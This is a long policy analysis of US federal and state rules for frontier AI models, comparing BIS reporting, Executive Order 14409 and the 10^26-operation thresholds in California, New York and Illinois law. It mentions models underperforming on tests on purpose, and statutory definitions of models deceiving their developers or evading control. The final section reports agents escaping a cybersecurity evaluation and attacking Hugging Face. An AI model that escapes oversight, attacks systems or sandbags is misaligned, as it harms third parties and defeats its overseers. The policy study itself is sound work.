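BIS has continued to survey other industries. On 16 November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, would survey about 500 organizations involved in additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). The agencies wanted to identify obstacles to using the technology in defense production, including the cost and time needed to prove that parts meet required standards.

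The survey almost certainly rests on section 705, the usual basis for BIS's industrial studies. If BIS had sent the questionnaire on the day of the announcement and allowed 30 days for answers, as it did for AI developers in 2024, they would have been due on 16 December, five days after the act was set to expire.

The 3D-printing survey is also a good example of what Congress had in mind when it authorized industry studies. The government wants more 3D-printed parts, asks manufacturers what is stopping them from making more, and can then change its own qualification rules or offer money under Title III. Mehra, who thought the AI reports Biden required looked more like preparation for regulation, would probably object less to this survey.

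Nothing in the act prevents BIS from sending a similar survey to AI developers, and it would not need a new presidential order or a compute threshold to do so. It could ask companies, for instance, whether they expect to train models for defense contractors over the next two years, how many chips they need and how they protect their weights. BIS's highest 2024 estimate of the number of companies above the thresholds was 15. Surveying three times that many would take 45 questionnaires, less than a tenth of the number in the additive manufacturing survey.

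The obstacle is political. The administration readily uses the Defense Production Act for other purposes. In October 2026, for example, it announced that it would spend $150 million under the act to increase gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. But that plan offered an industry money rather than imposing requirements on it. Trump had called Biden's requirements for AI companies burdensome, and his main order on the security of advanced models relies on companies' consent.

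### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns protecting government networks from AI-assisted attacks. The part closest to the 2023 reporting scheme gives federal agencies a chance to examine powerful models before their developers release them widely. As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, it works in three stages:

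1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the protection of classified systems, leads other agencies in developing a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
2. The agencies use the test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government up to 30 days to examine it before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

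The order left the agencies to define a covered frontier model and set up the voluntary framework for access within 60 days, by 1 August 2026. In a separate task with the same deadline, the Treasury Department was to lead the development of a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models.

Giving trusted partners a model before the public can help them defend their systems. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help an electricity company repair its own systems, but it can also help an attacker break into them, so the company benefits from having the model first. The government's 30-day period comes before the partners get access, so its testers can look for dangerous uses while very few people have the model.

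The order differs from the 2023 scheme in almost every important respect:

| | 2023 order | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | More than 10^26 operations in training | Performance on a classified test of cyber capability |
| Earliest point at which it applies | When a company plans a training run | When there is a model to test |
| Legal force | Mandatory for companies that BIS surveyed | Voluntary |
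| What the government gets | Written answers about training, weights and red-team tests | Access to the model itself |
| Main risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations and self-replication | Cyberattacks |

#### A test instead of a compute threshold

The new trigger resembles what the Center for Data Innovation wanted in 2024, when it objected that compute thresholds select the wrong models. A model trained with only 3 × 10^25 operations would have fallen below Biden's threshold even if it were excellent at breaking into computers, but Trump's order could cover it. The order would probably not cover a huge weather model, because such a model cannot break into computers.

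Testing can also account for computing used during inference, which a training threshold does not measure. Testers can give a model extra time and attempts, but they have to decide how much to allow, and a model that fails with an hour of computing might succeed with a week of it.

The disadvantage is that officials get no advance notice of training. Suppose a company trains a model from June to August 2027 and plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 December. Under BIS's proposed rule, it would have notified the government of the planned run by 15 January. Under Trump's order, the government might first see the model on 1 November, about nine and a half months later. Officials would then have a month to discover a dangerous capability before release, but it would be too late to ask whether the company was protecting the model properly during training.

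Keeping the test classified prevents developers from training their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on its questions, and prevents foreign governments from learning which attacks worry American officials most. However, a company may not be able to tell whether its model is covered, whereas it usually could with a compute threshold. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge whether the agencies have set the standard sensibly.

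The focus on cyber capability leaves out other dangers that Biden's order addressed. A specialized model that designs viruses would have crossed the 2023 threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations, but it might do badly on a hacking test. The Congressional Research Service sees this focus as part of a broader shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

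#### What access reveals

Biden's order did not require companies to run red-team tests. Government testers with access to a model can run their own tests, and can use the same tests on every model. Officials could therefore learn more about the dangerous cyber capabilities of a participating company's models under Trump's voluntary scheme than they did under Biden's mandatory one.

Access to a model does not show who holds copies of its weights, how many chips the company has bought or what the company plans to train next. The research service expects that participants may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results. Participants could, however, decline to answer or leave the scheme.

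This kind of cooperation has precedents in NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their public release. Those agreements did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish the test results.

The research service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The first problem seems the most serious, because officials can correct a bad definition or negotiate a longer window, but they cannot force a developer to join a voluntary scheme. Developers with the most to hide may also be the most likely to refuse.

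#### Sharing warnings and protecting information

Trump also told the Treasury and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. Mozilla had asked for something similar when it urged BIS to warn developers about threats the agency learned of from their reports. The clearinghouse had no new money, because the order relies on existing funds and the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funding for it.

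A company that volunteers information does not get the protection of section 705(d), which covers only information obtained under section 705. It would have to rely on other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits companies' liability when they share certain technical information about cyber threats and exempts that information from public disclosure. The September stopgap also extended this law only until 11 December 2026. If it lapses, lawyers might advise a company that has just found a serious flaw to share less.

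The research service adds that federal systems would become a target if they held sensitive details of models and cyber threats. Trade associations and safety groups had the same worry about emailing reports to BIS. The worry is perhaps greater here, since an intruder might be able to steal access to an unreleased model as well as a description of it.

A related document, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, followed on 5 June. It directed defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with companies on the security of data centers and advanced AI. This work could include sharing information and testing systems together, and officials could learn from it some of what Biden had wanted companies to report about their security measures.

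The memorandum also directed agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. This gives the government another way to get information, because an agency buying a model can require test results and security details as a condition of the contract, without using the Defense Production Act. The approach works only with companies that want to sell to the government, but most leading developers do.

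### The suspension of an Anthropic model

By 9 July 2026, the administration had gone beyond voluntary arrangements and required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service mentions this briefly as an example of an approach that Congress might compare with the voluntary order. It does not name the model or the legal authority for the requirement.

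Some authorities do not allow the government to block a model's release, or look unlikely to. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information but not stop a company from offering a product. Executive Order 14409 asks developers for access to their models and gives agencies no power to suspend a release. Title I of the act is stronger, but to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and critical to national defense. A model would be hard to describe as scarce because a company can copy it in minutes.

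Export controls are a more plausible basis. Commerce can restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to people in other countries and to some foreign nationals in the United States. An order under these controls could cut off many of a model's users, but it would not obviously allow the government to cut off Americans in the United States. The president could also invoke IEEPA, the sanctions law behind Biden's plan for foreign cloud customers, but that law has a similar limit because it requires a foreign interest.

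Whatever its basis, the suspension went far beyond anything in section 4.2(a) of Biden's order. Critics had worried that compulsory reporting would lead to government control over AI, but this direct government intervention in a company's product came a year and a half after Trump abolished the reporting duty.

The suspension also makes the voluntary scheme seem less voluntary, because a developer that has seen the government require a competitor to withdraw a model has good reason to offer early access to its own, in the hope of learning about any objection before release. But it could equally decide to withhold worrying test results for fear of the same response. A legal duty to report, with no immediate consequence for the product, might encourage more candor.

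### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what they called "super intelligence". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press article from that month, the companies agreed to check their own work through measures including internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

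The new accord resembles the voluntary commitments of 2023, which five of the six companies, all but xAI, had also signed. It puts less weight on testing for particular dangers and more on how each company supervises itself.

An outside auditor could be a useful source of information because it might examine the same security measures and test results that BIS had asked about, and would have more time and access than an official reading a questionnaire. But the company is the auditor's client, so unless the two agree to share the findings, or the government obtains them through a survey under section 705, federal officials may know only that an audit took place.

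### Bills that would require testing or reports

Congress could end the government's dependence on the Defense Production Act and companies' goodwill by passing a law specifically about advanced AI. At least one bill uses the threshold from Biden's order, more than 10^26 operations in training. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of systems above that threshold to take part in an Energy Department testing program and give the department information on request. A developer that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

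The bill is much stronger than the 2023 scheme because it would make participation in government testing a condition of release. A single day's fine would be a hundred times the current maximum for ignoring a BIS survey. The bill would also remove the argument that Congress never approved a compute threshold for AI.

The Congressional Research Service points to two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require developers to evaluate certain models before deploying them. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 outlines rules on transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models, but it is a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

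In July 2026 the research service still described mandatory testing as an option for Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, where supporters of mandatory testing or reports would have to reintroduce their bills.

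## Writing the 10^26 threshold into state law

By late 2026, three states had passed laws with a compute threshold, but Congress had not. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed that December, and the legislature rewrote it before it could take effect. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to determine which developers they cover.

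The threshold had reached a state legislature much earlier, in SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, while the federal order was still in force. He objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The difference in what the bills required probably mattered more to him than the threshold. SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent disasters and let the state sue them for damages, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report information.

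### The definitions

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which the bill's text (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024) defined as AI models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. An early version, analyzed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, had no cost test. It also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one above the threshold, a standard that would have been much harder to apply.

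SB 53, in the text titled AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), builds its coverage from four terms:

- A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power.
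- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

The first of these terms resolves a problem that BIS left open. A weather model trained with 1.02 × 10^26 operations is outside SB 53 because it isn't designed for general output. The definition also omits the federal order's requirement that a model perform well at dangerous tasks, so a developer can determine whether the law applies without testing the model. But SB 53 applies at a later stage than the federal scheme did. A company that has booked chips and scheduled a run for next month is not yet a frontier developer, because it has not started training.

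New York's legislature began with a definition much closer to SB 1047's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as any AI model trained with more than 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" at a cost above $100 million, or certain smaller models derived from one. BIS's proposed rule had described operations in almost the same words. The act's main duties applied to "large developers", those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

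Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes her complaint that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced the original definitions with California's four terms, almost word for word (New York State Senate, 2026).

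Illinois used the same terms. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the frontier-model threshold at more than 10^26 operations and the revenue threshold at more than $500 million. Governor JB Pritzker signed the final version, now *Public Act 104-0538*, on 6 July 2026.

The Michigan Legislature's proposed *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) sets its threshold in dollars rather than operations. It would cover a developer that has made a foundation model with at least $5 million of computing and, within the past 12 months, one or more foundation models with at least $100 million of computing in total. A company that trained ten models at $11 million each would meet both conditions, even though none of its models came near 10^26 operations.

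| Text | Role of 10^26 | Cost or revenue test | Later training | Models derived from others | Who may update the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Needed together with cost | Training cost above $100 million | Fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations, at over $10 million, created a new covered model | Copies and many modified versions were "derivatives" of the original | A state agency, by yearly regulation |
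| SB 53 (2025) | Enough alone for basic duties | Revenue above $500 million for full duties | Added to the original run | No separate category | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | Needed together with cost | Training cost above $100 million | Not addressed | Distilled models costing over $5 million to train | Legislature |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | No separate category | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state office from 2028 |
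| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | No separate category | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency from 2029 |
| Michigan HB 4668 (introduced 2025) | None | Computing costs of $5 million and $100 million | Not addressed | No separate category | Legislature |

### Cost and revenue

SB 1047's $100 million cost test could change which developers were covered, depending on the numerical precision they used in training. On Clark's assumptions, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million at 16-bit precision, so any developer above the compute threshold would also have met the cost test. At 8-bit precision they cost about $69 million, so a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million.

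Falling prices would have widened this gap. If the rent for a chip dropped from $2 an hour to $1, an 8-bit run would have had to reach about 2.9 × 10^26 operations to meet the bill's cost threshold. The bill also adjusted that dollar amount upward for inflation. Its effective compute threshold would therefore have risen over time without anyone deciding to raise it.

The cost test weakened the power to update the compute threshold. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the state's Government Operations Agency could change the compute thresholds but not the dollar ones. The agency could have raised the general compute threshold effectively, but lowering it would have had almost no effect. If the agency had concluded that better algorithms made models dangerous at 3 × 10^25 operations and lowered the threshold to match, the cost test would still have excluded a run of that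 size, which costs roughly $21 million to $42 million on the same assumptions.

In SB 53, revenue affects how much a developer must do, not whether the law applies. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the transparency report is less stringent for frontier developers that make less than $500 million. Revenue is easier to establish than the market cost of a training run, because a company already has accounts for the previous year, but it is a poor measure of resources. A start-up with no sales is not a large frontier developer even if it has raised $5 billion from investors. A supermarket chain with enough revenue would become one as soon as it started training its first frontier model.

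Hochul's change from cost to revenue therefore reduced some companies' duties and brought other companies under the law. A company that spent $150 million training a frontier model but earned little would have been subject to the original act's full duties, and is now subject only to the basic ones. A company that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 8-bit precision, for about $83 million, would have been outside the original act but is now a frontier developer.

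Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that New York exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research and California does not. A big university can easily have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so California might treat one that trained a frontier model as a large frontier developer. This is a remote possibility at current prices, but California could have included a simple exemption.

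### Later training and derived models

Under SB 53, a model's total counts the operations used in the first training run and in any significant changes its developer makes afterwards, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. New York and Illinois use the same rule. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, releases it and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, and the company becomes a frontier developer.

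This closes the gap that BIS's proposal left for training divided into stages. It also means a developer that keeps building new versions on old weights can cross the threshold without conducting a very large run. Like the federal order, the rule leaves open whether to count abandoned attempts, repeated calculations and the compute used to generate synthetic data.

The definition of a frontier developer matters when one company modifies another's model. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and another adds 6 × 10^24. The finished model's total is above 10^26, but California and New York count the computing power the *person* has used or intends to use. The first company used slightly less than 10^26 and the second far less, so neither seems to be a frontier developer. The same wording keeps a small business from being treated as a frontier developer when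 it fine-tunes an openly published frontier model for a few hundred dollars.

The engrossed Illinois bill is slightly less clear. It covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using computing power" that meets the threshold, and the threshold includes the computing power used in the original run. An official could argue that this covers the second company. The more natural reading is that the company must have used that much computing power itself, which would give the same result as in the other two states.

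SB 1047 had assigned responsibility for modified models in more detail. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the modified copy was generally a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to consider the risks from it. But the clause on lightly fine-tuned copies is flawed, because it covers only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excludes a copy that somebody fine-tuned for $5,000 to remove its safeguards, although the drafters were presumably worried about such cheap modifications.

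New York's original act was the only one of these texts to explicitly address knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. An earlier state Senate version covered every model distilled from a frontier model, whatever it cost. Legislators then added a minimum cost of $5 million, which on Clark's assumptions buys about 3.6 × 10^24 to 7.2 × 10^24 operations. The amended act dropped the separate category for distilled models.

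A developer might distill a 2 × 10^26 model into a smaller one using 8 × 10^24 operations. The smaller model would have been a frontier model under New York's original act, but it is not one under any of the three current laws. The developer is still covered because of its larger model, but it need not publish a transparency report for the smaller one. A rival that did the distilling would have no obligations under these laws. The original New York act probably would not have covered the rival either, because it applied only to large developers, which had to have spent over $100 million training frontier models. Distillation is a serious gap in any rule based on training compute, since a small model may inherit much of a large one's ability.

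### Who can change the number

SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to update both compute thresholds by regulation by 1 January 2027 and annually thereafter, with approval from a new Board of Frontier Models. The enacted laws leave the decision to legislators. California's Department of Technology must recommend, on the same schedule, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New York's new office within its financial regulator and Illinois's emergency management agency must include any recommended changes in their annual reports. New York's office can also adopt regulations to implement its act, but that power probably does not extend to changing a number in the statute.

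A related bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (SB 3312), would have required a state technology department to review the definitions. The Senate sent it back to a committee in May 2026, and SB 315 went ahead without that provision.

California's law gives the department three criteria for a good threshold: people should be able to know whether they are covered before they begin training or deploying a model, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Training compute does well on the first two but worse on the third, because the leading developers no longer disclose how many operations they use. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, to the extent that this is consistent with the act's purposes. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also uses 10^26, so passing it would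 give California no reason to choose another number.

### Why legislators kept 10^26

Lawmakers seem to have said very little about why they kept the 10^26 threshold. A statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats describes the targets of SB 315 as companies developing models such as ChatGPT and Claude, without mentioning computing operations. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 summarizes the bill's duties and names its sponsors, including Encode (formerly Encode Justice). Encode had told BIS in 2024 to abandon compute as soon as a better measure existed, so its support for SB 53 suggests that it did not think one existed yet. Otherwise, the reasons have to be inferred from the texts and the order in which they appeared.

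One plausible reason states chose 10^26 is that developers already knew the number, having had to consider it since October 2023. Foley & Lardner (2024) told clients that SB 1047's threshold mirrored Biden's, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* made the same comparison two years later, long after the federal order was rescinded. The resemblance does not prove what the drafters were thinking, but SB 1047's other provisions make it hard to doubt that they copied from the order. The bill defined a computing cluster with the order's figures of 10^20 OP/s and 100 Gbit/s, and required operators to check the identity of certain customers.

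SB 53 drops the federal cluster threshold, so its drafters evidently kept 10^26 on purpose. Keeping the familiar number avoided an argument over how to justify a new one, since nobody had identified a level of compute at which models become dangerous.

Another possible reason is that 10^26 covers few companies. SB 53's findings describe a need to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". According to the findings, smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which may require more legislation. Wiener had defended the threshold on similar grounds in 2024, as a way to exclude models that could not yet cause critical harm.

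By 2025, the 10^26 threshold no longer spared small companies as well as it had in 2023. If the compute for the largest models doubles every six to ten months, it grew by a factor of roughly 5 to 14 between Biden's order and the signing of SB 53. Keeping the threshold equally close to the frontier would have meant raising it to between 5 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^27. Legislators kept it at 10^26 and reserved the heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. The wish to spare small companies therefore explains the revenue test much better than it explains the compute threshold.

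Consistency between states was important in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the act with language similar to California's. The National Law Review connects the new revenue test to Hochul's negotiations and quotes the aim of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". But New York's original act already used 10^26. The desire to match California explains the other changes to the definition and gave legislators a reason to keep the threshold.

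Illinois acted last and could follow two earlier state laws. At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of advanced models operate in all of them. This seems right on the question of who is covered, since a company can do one calculation and use the result in all three states.

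Most likely, therefore, California kept a familiar number, which Illinois and the New York negotiators then had good reason to adopt. A shared threshold is also harder to change. If California follows its department's advice and moves to 10^27, developers will face different thresholds until Illinois and New York do the same.

### A developer with a 2 × 10^26 model and $200 million in revenue

A hypothetical company trains a general-purpose chatbot with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it nationwide in March 2027. The company had $200 million in revenue in 2026 and has no affiliates. On Clark's assumptions, the training cost between about $139 million and $278 million. The table compares what each text would require of the company if all of them were in force.

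| Text | Coverage | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Full | Written safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, risk assessment, reasonable care, yearly audit, incident reports |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer, not large | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protections |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Full, as a large developer | Published safety protocol, safeguards, test records, incident reports, no release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
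| RAISE Act as amended | Frontier developer, not large | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer, not large | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protections |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Full, if it developed the model within the past 12 months | Published safety protocol, transparency report every 90 days, yearly audit, whistleblower protections |

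The basic transparency report is not demanding. The company must publish its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most companies would publish nearly all of this anyway to sell the model. The company does not have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk or summarize its risk assessments, and the main civil penalties in all three enacted laws apply only to large frontier developers.

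If the developer's revenue reached $600 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer in all three states at the start of 2028. If a technology company with $10 billion in annual revenue bought the developer in June 2027, the developer would become one immediately, because the laws count affiliates' revenue from the preceding year. But the technology company would have no obligations under any of the three laws if the group's largest model had used only 9 × 10^25 operations.

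## State duties above the threshold compared with the federal reports

The state laws require a company with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish information that BIS would have kept confidential. But the company can reserve chips for its next model and finish training it without notifying any state. The state laws mostly concern how developers manage their existing models, while Biden's order also covered what companies were planning.

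California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws will apply a year later, but Illinois will not require audits until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### What large frontier developers must do

All three laws require a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risk. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights.

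SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

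California sets no minimum safeguards, but a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can usually drop a commitment it no longer wants to keep.

A large developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, excluding sharing mainly for evaluation. A company could therefore let federal testers examine a model under Executive Order 14409 without publishing a report, but would have to publish one once it gave the model to an electricity company to use. Morrison Foerster describes New York's frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's.

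Some risks arise before a model is released, such as when a developer lets the model operate the developer's servers. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Illinois also requires regular summaries.

#### Incidents, whistleblowers and audits

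Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. In California these are:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

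A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. MultiState reports a 72-hour deadline in New York. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but developers must notify both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

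California's new whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for these risks does not get the new protections, although the state's general whistleblower law still protects reports of legal violations. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Illinois also has whistleblower protections (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), but New York dropped them from its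 final act.

Only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law also governs auditors' access and the publication of their results, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York instead requires large developers to register with a new office in its Department of Financial Services (DFS) and pay assessments that fund its oversight.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
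|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Receiving agency | Cal OES | DFS office | Emergency management agency, and the attorney general for incidents |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

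Only the attorney general can seek penalties in California and Illinois. Sources differ on who enforces New York's law. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), written before the March amendments, assigned enforcement to the attorney general and oversight to the DFS office. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote after the amendments that DFS itself has broad enforcement authority. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, the source for the New York penalty amounts, also says DFS imposes the penalties.

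### What BIS would have learned and the states do not

The 2023 order and the BIS proposal would have given the government a different set of facts.

| Information | Federal scheme | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Notice up to six months ahead | Not collected |
| Large clusters | Existence, location and total computing power | Not collected |
| Who owns and who holds model weights | Confidential answers | Not collected |
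| Security of weights | Confidential answers | Public description, with redactions |
| Red-team testing | Results of tests the company had run | Public summary of risk assessments at deployment |
| Risks from internal use | Only if BIS asked | Confidential summaries, usually every three months |
| Serious incidents | Only if BIS asked | Confidential reports within days |

The federal report would have come months before the state one. Suppose a California company trains a model from June to August 2027, begins using it internally in September and gives it to outside customers on 1 December. Under the BIS proposal, the company would have notified the federal government by 15 January 2027. Under SB 53, Cal OES might first learn of the model from a risk summary at the end of September, eight and a half months later. That summary would cover the model only if the company had assessed the risk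 of using it internally, because the duty is to summarize "any assessment". Otherwise, Cal OES may first learn of the model from the public transparency report in December.

A California company with enough revenue must have a published framework once it starts training its first frontier model, but it does not have to announce the training run. An established developer already has a framework, so it can start another run without producing a new document.

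The states ask how a developer protects model weights but not which companies hold copies. Under California's incident rule, if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to Cal OES. BIS's quarterly questions would not have guaranteed a prompt warning either, but officials could have asked where the weights were and who had access to them.

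The risk assessment summaries that the states require are less detailed than the results BIS wanted. A company might state in its summary that its model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons, while BIS could have asked for the test scores and how the company obtained them. Biden's order also included tests of whether a model could influence real or virtual events, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not specifically cover political influence. A developer can also leave out dangerous information that its model provides if the same information is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

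Publication partly makes up for this lack of detail. Researchers can compare companies' frameworks and point out weak ones, which they could not have done with answers to BIS. Publishing security arrangements would also help thieves, so SB 53 lets a developer redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and must keep the unredacted text for five years, but does not have to send it to the state.

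California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from public records requests. The attorney general and Cal OES may forward incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, so federal officials could receive a little of this information without using the Defense Production Act. The forwarding provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, which would be the most useful for learning about unreleased models.

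### The first year of SB 53

According to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, Cal OES has set up a website where developers and the public can file reports confidentially. The agency's first anonymized report on incidents is due from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must produce one on employees' reports. Until those appear, outsiders can read the companies' published documents but have no official count of the reports the state has received.

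The first major test of the incident rule came in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents that had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

That conclusion is understandable given the law's text. Nobody is reported to have died or been injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category, deception, also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 therefore did not require a report on an incident that most people would expect a law on frontier AI to cover. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined incidents more broadly. Its definition did not require injury and expressly included a model acting autonomously without a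 user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the earlier one.

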